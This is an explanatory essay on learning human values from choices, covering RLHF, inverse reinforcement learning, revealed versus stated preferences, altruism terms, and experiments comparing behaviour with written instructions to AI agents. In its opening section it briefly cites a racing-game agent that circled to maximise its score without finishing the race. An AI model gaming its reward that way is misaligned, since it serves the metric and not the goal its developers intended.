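# Whether learning human values needs more than revealed preferences

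## What an AI system learns when it learns values

Value learning means using data about people to infer the objective that an AI system should pursue. The alternative is for a programmer to write the objective by hand, which is hard even for small tasks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, where it is unclear what formula should reward it. A formula that looks right can also produce unintended behaviour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an artificial agent that developers trained to maximise its score in a racing game. The agent drove in circles, scored highly and never finished the race.

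People can usually recognise a good result when they see one, and what they do and say is evidence of what they want. Value learning tries to infer their objectives from that evidence. How much it can infer depends partly on technical factors and partly on what we mean by "values". The inference is harder when the people in the data care about one another.

### From a choice to a utility

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat nearly every kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. The learner (the program that does the inferring) observes the choice. It does not observe the person's utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Machine-learning researchers usually call the function they are after a reward function. To get from one to the other the learner needs a choice model, which is an assumption about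 how preferences produce choices. For every candidate utility function the choice model gives the probability of the choice that the person in fact made, and Bayes' rule then turns this around:

P(utility | choice) ∝ P(choice | utility) × P(utility)

The learner uses a choice model to estimate utility from people's choices. The designer often has to guess the set of options as well. If somebody switches a robot off, the other option was to leave it running, so the learner can infer that the robot was about to do something bad. A row of shoes by the front door is also evidence of preferences, because somebody took the trouble to line them up. If the designer wrongly assumes that a commuter could have taken the train, the learner will conclude that she drives because she likes it.

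The usual choice model is the logistic rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. For two options A and B it is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(B) − U(A)]))

where U(A) and U(B) are the utilities of the options and β measures how closely the person's choices follow them. At β = 0 the person tosses a coin. As β grows towards infinity she always takes the better option, so that, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out, a single parameter covers everything from random to optimal choice.

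If B is better than A by 2 units and β is 1, the person picks B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. A learner that starts out undecided between "B is better by 2" and "A is better by 2" should therefore put 88% on the first after seeing her pick B once, and 98% after seeing her pick it twice. The value of β determines how much the learner should infer from a single choice. With β = 0.1, the first pick would have moved it only from 50% to 55%.

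The formula also limits what choices can reveal about utilities. If somebody picks B 88% of the time, β × [U(B) − U(A)] equals 2, which fits a utility gap of 2 with β = 1 just as well as a gap of 1 with β = 2. Adding ten units to the utility of both options doesn't change the choice probabilities either.

The randomness in people's choices can be read in two ways. Rawat and Rust explain that economists generally assume a person picks the best option every time, for reasons the observer only partly sees. One early strand of machine-learning work treats the same randomness as error. If a person takes the longer road home, they had an errand to run under the first reading and made a mistake under the second. Neither reading accounts for mistakes that consistently go in the same direction. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a fixed β treats all departures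 from utility as uniform noise, and a learner that works this way can end up fitting the bias as if it were part of what people want.

### Learning from behaviour and learning from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, and the system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most of it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward from observed behaviour. The behaviour is normally a sequence of steps, so the choice model has to account for later consequences. For example, a driver may take a slow street because it leads to a fast one. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimate improved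 route quality by 16 to 24%. Economists independently developed much the same mathematics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists cases to which they apply it, such as workers choosing between job offers and physicians whose treatment decisions imply some trade-off between risk and benefit. In both fields, many rewards fit the same behaviour, and the researcher needs further assumptions to pick one.

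Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns from comparisons, to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Annotators compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, then learns to score answers so that the logistic rule applied to the scores predicts the annotators' marks. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that a newer variant, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model but still learns from preference data.

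It is unclear what annotators' marks are evidence of. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up an argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that an annotator's comparison is better understood as a judgment that an answer meets certain criteria than as the preference of the person who will use the system. An annotator who enjoys rude jokes may still mark the polite answer as better, because she understands the task that way. The reward model has then learned a standard rather than anyone's taste, though that may well be what the developer wanted. RLHF also pools a mark against a cruel answer with a mark for shorter sentences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that it has no way to tell important feedback from trivial feedback.

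### What people do, say and have reason to want

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. A stated preference is one that the person reports in words, ratings or instructions. A normative preference is what the person has reason to want, which may differ from the other two.

A worker puts 3% of her pay into a retirement plan because that was the figure already on the form. If a colleague asks, she says she should be saving 15%. Suppose she would do best to save 8% until she has paid down an expensive loan. Her revealed preference is 3%, her stated preference is 15%, and her normative preference is 8%.

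The worker is hypothetical, but the gap between what people say and what they do is well documented. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, report a survey at one company in which two-thirds of respondents said they saved too little. A third of these planned to raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. Their inaction is weak evidence that they didn't really want to save more, because saving choices depend heavily on the enrolment rules. At four companies that changed those rules, between 25% and 43% of employees were in the retirement plan six months after hire when they had to sign up for it, and between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. A learner that inferred values from enrolment alone would conclude that the second group cared far more about saving for retirement.

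RLHF comparisons fall between the first two kinds. Smart and colleagues trace the method to revealed preference theory, and its mathematics does come from there, since it infers a hidden utility from an observed pick. But *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* uses "revealed" only for immediate, actual choices. An annotator does not bear the consequences of the answer she marks, so her comparisons are closer to survey data.

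Beshears and colleagues define normative preferences as those that represent a person's "true interests". This definition causes no problems for a retirement plan, where the interests at stake are mostly the saver's own. But people can also have reason to want things that don't benefit them. For example, a person can have reason to want a clinic in a town that she will never visit.

### Caring about other people

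The simplest way to put such concern into a utility function is to add one term:

U_i = r_i + λ_i × (average interest of the others)

r_i is person i's own interest, meaning how good the outcome is for her, leaving out her concern for anyone else. The altruism weight λ_i (lambda) is how much she values the others' interests relative to her own. The second term averages the others' r rather than their U, because otherwise her utility would depend on her neighbour's, which would depend on hers.

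Suppose a resident has to choose between two sites for a bus stop. Site A, at her door, is worth 5 to her and an average of 0 to her neighbours. Site B, down the road, is worth 4 to her and an average of 3 to them.

| λ | U(A) | U(B) | Chance that she picks B (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 27% |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 88% |
| −0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 8% |

With λ = 0 she is selfish and leans towards A. With λ = 1 the average interest of her neighbours counts for as much as her own, and she usually picks B. Her preference switches from A to B at λ = 1/3, where the two sites tie. With λ below 0 she is hostile. She counts a gain to the neighbours as a loss to herself, so she avoids B more firmly than a selfish person would. Gabriel observes that people do sometimes want to harm others or to see them fail.

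In a town of 100 people, a resident who counts everyone equally, herself included, has λ = 99. With λ = 1, which is easy to mistake for perfect impartiality, she gives each of the 99 others one ninety-ninth of the weight she gives herself. The formula leaves out people who do good for reasons other than the outcome, such as duty or the wish to think well of themselves.

Revealed preference theory can accommodate all of this, although critics sometimes write as if it assumed selfishness. *Testing consumer theory* applies it to charitable giving. The donors in its model care about two goods, their own consumption and the benefit their donation provides, and the test is whether their choices are consistent, not whether they are selfish. If a donor picks one combination of the two goods when she could have afforded another, she should not pick the other when she can still afford the first.

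A choice does not directly show how U divides into r and λ. The resident who picks site B may care about her neighbours, or she may simply like the walk. Telling these motives apart requires more data and a choice model that includes λ.

### Which data, and which target

Whether AI should learn values from behaviour involves two questions. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) separates the normative problem of deciding what the target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what people in fact want. The epistemic problem is about data and choice models, but the normative problem would remain even if the data were perfect. Großmann adds a third problem, which is that the target changes over time and AI systems may themselves change it.

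Choice data can be used to learn different things. A firm designing a fitness app may study choices only to predict what will sell. *Preferences as fairness judgments* describes this use, in which the estimated values carry no normative weight. Beshears and colleagues instead use choices to work out what people have reason to want. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes a holder a third less likely to pay it again the next month. From this they conclude that the later behaviour reflects holders' normative preferences and that most of the early fees were mistakes. The payment records contain only choices, and the economists added the reasonable judgment that the fourth year deserves more trust than the first.

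Gabriel argues that nobody can work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or already believe, because people could be mistaken. He lists six possible aims for an AI system: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, interests, and values. Each has strengths and weaknesses. Developers can also write out the aim in prose. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) contrasts RLHF with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training from written principles, and with OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. Writing out the aim reduces the need for inference, but somebody still has to decide what to write.

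Until behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s, economists agreed that the preferences people reveal in choice also measure their welfare, as *Debiasing or regularisation?* recounts. Findings such as the enrolment figures ended that agreement, but many AI researchers still write as if it held. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on value alignment. Of these, 79% gave no definition or description of values, and 82% used people's preferences in their place. The 82% figure probably overstates how common it is to substitute preferences for values, because Smart and colleagues built their sample from citations to four well-known papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. The 79% figure is harder to attribute to the choice of papers, since they had already excluded those that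 mentioned value alignment only in passing.

As a modest remedy, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) proposes that researchers state both the behaviour they model and the normative concept they invoke, and that they not write "human values" when they have measured only general preferences, unless they can justify the step. The hostile resident shows why the step needs justifying. Suppose a learner has watched her for years and correctly estimated that her λ is −0.5. Nothing is left to learn about her preferences, but we still have to decide whether a planning system should count her wish to keep the bus stop away from her neighbours.

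## Inferring preferences from what people choose

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed a method for inferring preferences from behaviour in 1938, long before anyone tried to train a machine on such data. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. An observer who knows the prices, her budget and what she bought can infer this without asking her anything.

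### A test of consistency

It takes at least two purchases to show that someone's choices are inconsistent. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 12 euros a week to spend on apples and pears. In week 1 an apple costs 1 euro and a pear costs 2. In week 2 the prices swap.

| | Buys in week 1 | Buys in week 2 | Week 2 basket at week 1 prices | Week 1 basket at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 apples, 2 pears | 2 apples, 8 pears | 18 euros | 18 euros |
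| Ben | 2 apples, 5 pears | 5 apples, 2 pears | 9 euros | 9 euros |

Ann buys more of whatever is cheap. She couldn't have afforded the other week's basket in either week, so her choices don't conflict. Ben's choices do conflict. In week 1 he passed over 5 apples and 2 pears, which would have left him 3 euros in change. In week 2 he bought that basket, although his week 1 basket would have left him 3 euros. Nobody with stable tastes who prefers more fruit to less would do both.

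The general form of this test is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which Andreoni and Miller (2002) set out in *Giving According to GARP*. A is directly revealed preferred to B if a person chose A when she could have had B. If she chose A over B and B over C, A is indirectly revealed preferred to C. GARP then rules out her choosing C when A would have cost less than her budget. If A would have cost exactly her budget, choosing C doesn't violate GARP, because she may be indifferent between the two.

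Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, which Hal Varian later restated in terms of GARP, shows that a person's choices from ordinary budgets pass GARP if and only if they maximise some well-behaved utility function. "Well-behaved" means roughly that the person prefers more to less and doesn't prefer extremes to mixtures. For Ann, one such function is √apples + √pears. Another is the smaller of (apples + 2 × pears) and (2 × apples + pears). Under either function, the baskets she bought were the best she could afford. But the first function ranks 12 apples and no pears below her week 1 basket (3.5 against 4.2), while the second ranks the two equally. Passing GARP therefore shows that some utility function fits a person's choices, but not which one.

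As with the charitable donors in the previous section, the two goods can be money for oneself and money for a stranger.

### Giving as a consistent preference

In a standard dictator game, one person divides a sum of money between herself and an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Andreoni and Miller varied the price of giving by having 176 students from economics courses each divide tokens under eight different budgets, or eleven in the final session. Under one budget, a token was worth three points to the student if she kept it and one point to the stranger if she passed it on, so she gave up three points for each point the stranger received. Another budget reversed these values. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters picked one decision at random and paid it out.

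The students gave more when each point they gave up brought the stranger more points. They passed on an average of 3.4 out of 40 tokens when they had to give up four points for the stranger to get one, and 14.8 when they had to give up only a quarter of a point. Eighteen of the 176 students broke a consistency axiom at least once, but for fourteen of them an infinitesimal change to their choices would have removed the violation. Andreoni and Miller measured how serious a violation was with an index of how far a person's budgets would have to shrink before the contradiction disappeared. Ben would score 0.75, because the baskets he passed over cost 9 of his 12 euros. Only three students scored below 0.95, Andreoni and Miller's threshold. The other 98% chose as if they were maximising a utility function that covered both their own money and the stranger's.

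Passing the test means little if random choices would pass too, so Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. Of these, 78% violated the axioms with eight budgets and 95% with eleven, so the eight-budget version would pass about a fifth of people who choose at random.

The students differed widely in what they maximised. About 23% kept everything. Another 14% always gave the stranger the same payoff as themselves, and 6% assigned the tokens to whichever of the two got more for them. With two people, the formula from the previous section becomes U = r_self + λ × r_other. The students who kept everything fit λ = 0, and those who maximised the total fit λ = 1. The equal splitters fit no value of λ. Somebody with a fixed λ gives everything away when λ is above the price of giving and nothing when it is below, whereas the equal splitters maximise the smaller of the two payoffs.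 To cover the remaining students as well, Andreoni and Miller fitted the function

U = [a × r_self^ρ + (1 − a) × r_other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on one's own payoff and ρ measures how willing the person is to trade one payoff against the other. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the rule of the equal splitters.

Some students also paid to make the stranger worse off. In the last session, the division of tokens was fixed, and 34 students could choose only how much each token was worth, up to 10 cents. With 10 tokens for herself and 130 for the stranger, a student who chose 6 cents instead of 10 gave up 40 cents and cost the stranger $5.20. Eight students reduced the value at least once, mostly when the stranger was ahead. So a person's λ can be positive when she is ahead and negative when she is behind, and a learner that estimates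 one λ per person will miss this.

The experiment held the setting fixed, and its subjects were economics students playing for a few dollars. When giving the stranger a point meant losing one of their own, they gave away 23% of the money. Two other laboratories that used a stricter, "double-blind" form of anonymity found 9% and 15%. If utility depended only on the two people's payoffs, the anonymity procedure should have made no difference. Andreoni and Miller accept that theories of altruism may have to include features of the situation as well as the money.

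### Why use choices at all

The oldest argument for trusting choices over words is that people can lose money by what they choose. A student who gives away a token has less money afterwards, but she can call herself generous in a questionnaire without losing any. Choices are also plentiful. The trips in the Google Maps study were already on record, and nobody could have interviewed all the travellers.

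Another argument for taking choices at face value is that it respects the chooser by leaving her to decide what is good for her. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes this as the standard position in welfare economics. A planner who departs from it has to explain why he knows better than she does, and many planners who thought they knew better were wrong. Experiments would have to test whether choices predict people's wishes better than written instructions do, but respect would still be a reason to rely on choices even if they did not.

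All three arguments assume that the observer can tell what preference lies behind a choice.

### One behaviour, many goals

GARP can test whether a person could be maximising something, but it can't show that she is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits the explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how she gets from wants to actions, including all her biases. For the resident in the previous section, R is what she wants, and the planner is how those wants lead her to pick site B for the bus stop.

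| Explanation | Value of A | Value of B | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants R and is good at getting it | 5 | 7 | takes the highest | B |
| She wants −R and always does the worst she can | −5 | −7 | takes the lowest | B |
| She wants nothing and picks B from habit | 0 | 0 | takes B regardless | B |

A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R make the same choice in the bus stop case and in every other, because whatever scores highest on R scores lowest on −R. Further observation therefore can't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway. They assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help. Whatever the learner then does on the person's behalf,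 there is some reward function, compatible with everything it has seen, under which its plan falls short of the best plan by at least half as much as any plan could.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out that the resident is a flawless self-saboteur. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and the self-saboteur's program is the competent resident's with two minus signs added. The explanation from habit is probably shorter than the true one, since it needs only a record of what she does. A realistic account of a human planner also has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture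 that realistic accounts are more complex, and they give arguments but no proof. The results about complexity also depend on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the right explanation is the shortest.

Their poker example is less artificial. Alice holds a full house, which only four tens can beat, and Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and infers from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he has the four tens. Her goals in the two stories are opposites, but in both she acts sensibly on what she believes. A friend could find out which story is true by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but only because the friend assumes that people usually pursue what they want.

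Armstrong and Mindermann call such background beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational "normative assumptions". Nobody can derive them from behaviour alone, but people share enough of them to understand one another. The logistic rule describes somebody who tends to choose what she values if β is positive, and the self-saboteur if β is negative. A designer who restricts β to positive numbers is therefore also making a normative assumption, though a very safe one.

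Assumptions are less safe when all the competing explanations are believable. For example, a resident who picks site A may be selfish, or she may care a good deal about her neighbours but be wrong about where they walk.

### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Even a designer who makes sensible assumptions will get some details of the choice model wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines how much these errors matter for the three choice models that most inverse reinforcement learning relies on. It works out how far a person's real behaviour can depart from each model before a learner with unlimited data infers the wrong reward.

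A learner that assumes perfect choice tolerates no departure from it. A learner that assumes the logistic rule still recovers a reward for which the right behaviour is optimal, as long as the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. Her mistakes can follow a very different pattern from the one the rule predicts. To rank all the inferior plans correctly as well, the learner needs her to follow the rule exactly, though it may be wrong about β. The third model, maximum causal entropy, treats people as if they valued some randomness in their own actions. It tolerates more departure than perfect choice and less than the logistic rule.

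None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies a reward for each step she has to wait. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, as Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all plans identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. However small the error in the discount factor, no one can guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5, and at 0.5 the two have little to do with each other. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

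A small error can matter this much because large rewards can cancel out. A gain of 1,000 now and a loss of 1,010.10 one step later add up to zero for someone with a discount factor of 0.99, so she behaves as if neither existed. At 0.98, the same pair is worth about 10. If the other things she cares about differ by only 1 or 2, that 10 outweighs them in the ranking.

Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, someone who prefers B to A by 0.01 picks B 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers A by 0.01 picks B 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is enough to make an observer confuse the two.

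These theorems describe worst cases over all conceivable reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some of those functions in advance may give better guarantees, provided the true reward is among those that remain. The theorems also matter less when the goal is only to imitate behaviour. Google's routes, for example, can improve even if the fitted reward isn't what drivers value. For learning what people value, Skalse and Abate recommend checking the inferred reward carefully and combining behaviour with other kinds of data.

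### Choosing against one's own welfare

Sen (1977) argued in *Rational Fools* that the utility function a person's choices maximise need not measure her own welfare if she cares about others. A learner could therefore recover this function correctly and still not have a measure of her welfare.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy, in which other people's fortunes affect a person's own welfare, from commitment, in which a person chooses something she believes is worse for her than another available option. Someone who feels ill at the thought of torture is showing sympathy. If the thought leaves her feeling no worse, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, she is showing commitment.

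The bus stop example shows why this matters for a learner. Site A was worth 5 to the resident herself, and site B was worth 4 to her and 3 to her neighbours. She picks B, and the learner correctly estimates λ = 1, so U is 5 for A and 7 for B. She would make the same choices from sympathy or from commitment, but the effect on her own welfare differs. If she acts from sympathy, her neighbours' gain is also a gain for her, and B leaves her better off by 2. If she acts from commitment, she chose B because she thought it fair, and it leaves her worse off by 1.

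Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair, but when asked which he would have taken, he says the small one. The second replies that the first has therefore got what he wanted. This reply is fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, since he would then have been happy to see his friend with the large one. It fails if he would have taken it out of commitment, because he would have been making a sacrifice, which his friend has now imposed on him. In *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, Peacock (2019) notes that sympathy is less troublesome for orthodox theory than commitment. Peacock also thinks that the apple story leaves much unclear. The story doesn't rule out, for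 instance, that the first boy would have taken the small apple to look well brought up.

Sen criticised the assumption that people pursue their own interest in every act. It can be defended by defining a person's interest as whatever she chooses, which makes the assumption true of everybody. Sen called this definitional egoism and objected that it yields an arbitrarily narrow idea of rationality. He also held that his criticisms did not depend on how anyone defined "rational".

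Andreoni and Miller's results support part of Sen's argument. Fewer than a quarter of their students were perfectly selfish, even with a stranger they would never identify. But the experiment can't separate sympathy from commitment, because a student who splits equally may enjoy an equal split or may simply think it right. The results also count against one reading of Sen. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* takes commitment to cast doubt on the whole project of representing economic behaviour as utility maximisation, but such a representation exists for 98% of the students. Commitment instead undermines the inference that if a person's choices maximise U, then U measures how well off she is.

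### When choices are mistakes

People who act from commitment go against their own interest on purpose, but people also do so unintentionally. Beshears and colleagues name five conditions that make a gap between revealed and normative preferences more likely: complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times, and passive choice, where somebody accepts a default without actively deciding.

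The evidence is clearest for passive choice, and comes from the enrolment figures in the previous section. In lecture slides on retirement saving, one of the economists, Laibson (2010), adds a middle case. After a year, 50% of employees had joined the plan with a simplified sign-up form, 70% when the company asked everybody to choose whether to join, and 90% with automatic enrolment. All three figures record what people did, and Laibson asks which of them shows the normative preference. Some employees keep a default because they never get round to changing it, and others because they take it for advice.

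Choices made for other people's sake often meet several of these conditions at once. Unlike a shopper who bites into a bad pear, a donor seldom sees the result of her choice, so she learns little from one donation to the next. Charities also advertise to her, and the benefits may be years away. If choices are an unreliable guide to what a person has reason to want for herself, they may well be a worse guide to what she has reason to want for others.

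Beshears and colleagues propose six ways to learn about normative preferences from behaviour. One is to make people choose actively, as in Laibson's 70% case. Another is to look at choices after long experience, as with the credit card holders who learned to avoid fees. A researcher can also pool the choices of many people, ask them what they prefer, or study people who are well informed. The sixth way is to fit a model that estimates preferences and biases separately. Each method needs a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. An example is the assumption that attentive people make fewer mistakes than inattentive people, which hardly anybody would dispute but which doesn't come from the data.

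### Adding terms to the utility function

Economists generally reply to these cases by adding more to the utility function. If people give money away, the function can include the recipient's payoff, as Andreoni and Miller's does. If they act from duty, it can include a term for doing what they think is right. If they stay with a default, it can include the trouble of filling in the form to change it. Andreoni and Miller go further, suggesting that preferences may shift systematically with features of the situation, such as anonymity or how a question is framed.

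The reply is correct that some enlarged function will always fit, but that is also its main weakness. Ben's shopping becomes consistent as soon as the function can assign pears a higher value in week 1. In the extreme case, the reward function assigns 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations. Under that function the person never makes a mistake, and anyone who wants to help them learns nothing from it.

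Short of that limit, different added terms can explain the same choices. A worker who stays at a 3% contribution may dislike saving or dislike filling out forms, and we can't tell which from her contribution alone. Zhu argues that brain measurements can distinguish between two decision models that fit the same choices, if the models predict different brain signals. But Zhu adds that no data can settle the normative problem.

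Andreoni and Miller limited these drawbacks by adding very little. Their function has only two arguments, most random choosers would have failed their test, and they checked their estimates against other experiments. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma they had run earlier, 20% of people cooperated, and the estimates implied a rate between 6% and 22%. An added term is worth including when a check like this could have shown it to be wrong.

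A duty term raises a further problem if an AI system chooses on somebody's behalf. Suppose the resident's utility of 7 for site B consists of 4 for her own interest and 3 for acting fairly, and the function predicts her choices perfectly. If the system picks the site for her, she has not acted, fairly or unfairly, so it is unclear whether the 3 still counts. Without it, site B is worth 4 to her, which is less than the 5 for site A.

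## Asking people what they want

One could ask the resident whether her 3 units for acting fairly still count when an AI system picks the bus stop. She might say that she wanted to do the fair thing herself, or that she wanted a fair result and doesn't mind who achieves it. Her past choices can't show which is true, because she made all of them herself.

### What words can add

People can give the reasons behind their choices. The resident's choice of site B is consistent with any λ, since she may simply like the walk. But she might also say, truthfully, how much more she would value site A than site B if she ignored her neighbours. A learner could then infer that her λ is at least 1/3, the value at which the two sites tie.

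Some developers already collect reasons along with choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 annotators from five countries made 233,319 comparisons of AI answers. For 44% of the comparisons, the annotators also explained their choice. One annotator liked an answer for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace". Her choice alone would have fit many other explanations, such as a preference for longer answers.

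People can also ask for something that nobody has offered them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but is offered only apples and bananas, so no choice can show what they want. The researchers found the same problem with AI answers. When 15,000 people in five countries chose between answers that expressed different values, some leaned towards traditional values and others towards secular ones. But when language models wrote sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained an answer that leaned traditional. A mourner who wants a chatbot to draw on her faith will rarely see such an answer, though she could ask for one in a sentence. Offering better options also helps. The figure rose to 60% when the researchers told the models to write four answers representing diverse values.

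Finally, people have views about lives that their own choices don't affect. Hardly anyone decides whether a distant town should have a clinic, so there is no choice to observe, but many people could say what they think and why. These statements are also the hardest to check, because the speaker won't use the clinic and loses nothing if her answer is wrong.

### Choices against written instructions

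Statements are only useful to a learner if people can put their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 adults in the United States. Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, where a lottery is a set of money prizes with known probabilities. She then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries on her behalf, and she could look back at her choices while writing. Ellis and Huang gave one agent her 13 choices and another her written instructions. Both agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5.

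The subject then made her own choices in 13 new pairs, not knowing that the researchers would score the agents against them. Her bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, which could be her own or an agent's, so she had a reason to write useful instructions.

The agent with the choices predicted 74% of the new choices, and the agent with the instructions predicted 71%. The difference is statistically significant but small. An agent that had no information about the subject predicted 65%, so her choices added nine percentage points to Claude's baseline accuracy and her instructions added six. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75%.

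Two choices from the more difficult pairs were enough to match the written instructions. The same number from the easy pairs, in which one lottery was plainly better, brought the agent only to 68%, presumably because most people choose the same way in them.

The instructions did worse mainly because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote instructions based on a subject's 13 choices, an agent that followed them got 73%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the score of the agent that saw the choices. Claude's instructions ran to about 1,500 characters and the subjects' to about 240. This shows that words can convey this kind of preference. But Claude worked from the choices, so the result doesn't show that the subjects could have written as much about themselves if they had tried harder.

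Subjects had the most trouble describing their preferences when their choices broke the rules of expected utility theory, under which people weight the value of each prize by its probability. Suppose somebody prefers a certain $3 to an 80% chance of $4. The theory implies that she should also prefer a 25% chance of $3 to a 20% chance of $4, because both probabilities have been divided by four. Many people instead switch to the 20% chance of $4. Ellis and Huang counted up to four similar reversals per subject. The two agents did about equally well for subjects who showed none. For subjects who showed all four, the agent with the choices had a lead about six points larger. People who switch have more complicated preferences to describe, but their choices reflect those preferences even if they can't describe them.

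Ellis and Huang also let subjects decide which agent should act for them. The agent based on their choices was more accurate for 46% of subjects, and the agent based on their instructions for 28%. Excluding ties, 56% of subjects picked the agent that was more accurate for them, which is not significantly better than chance. Most subjects picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

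The experiment scored agents against subjects' later choices, so it doesn't show whether choices are better evidence than statements of what people have reason to want. Suppose a subject had written, "I always grab the safe option and regret it, so take the higher average." An agent that obeyed her would have scored badly if she then grabbed the safe option again. The subjects also knew that their first 13 choices would go to an AI agent, and people sometimes behave differently when they know they are training one. And only the subject's own money was at stake. Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases in which statements and choices may differ, for example because people want to look good.

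When a person's choices and instructions conflict, somebody has to decide which should count. Ellis and Huang gave agents both and looked at the cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. How much a person's words count against her behaviour therefore already depends on which model she uses.

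### General priorities and particular requests

Ellis and Huang's subjects wrote instructions for one narrow task. Users of AI assistants more often state general priorities, such as wanting answers to be accurate or concise. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined whether such priorities match what people reward. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants rated seven qualities of AI answers, including factuality, creativity and safety, from 0 to 100 by how important each was to them. Each participant then held a few conversations. Up to four language models answered the opening request of each conversation, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. This gave Chen and colleagues 29,347 scored answers, which they could compare with other answers to the same request.

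Length, which was not among the seven qualities, was the feature most strongly associated with a high score. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with a gain of about 2 points, and refusals or disclaimers with a loss of about 2.

Chen and colleagues found that participants who said a quality mattered more also rewarded it more on one of two measures of that quality. The first measure used features of the text, such as the number of warnings and caveats for safety. When a participant placed a quality one standard deviation higher among her priorities, the weight she gave to the matching text feature rose by only 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second measure was how much of the quality other participants had perceived in the model that wrote the answer. On this measure, the weight rose by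 0.85 points. The association disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with other people's perceptions of a different quality, so it doesn't just reflect a general liking for good models.

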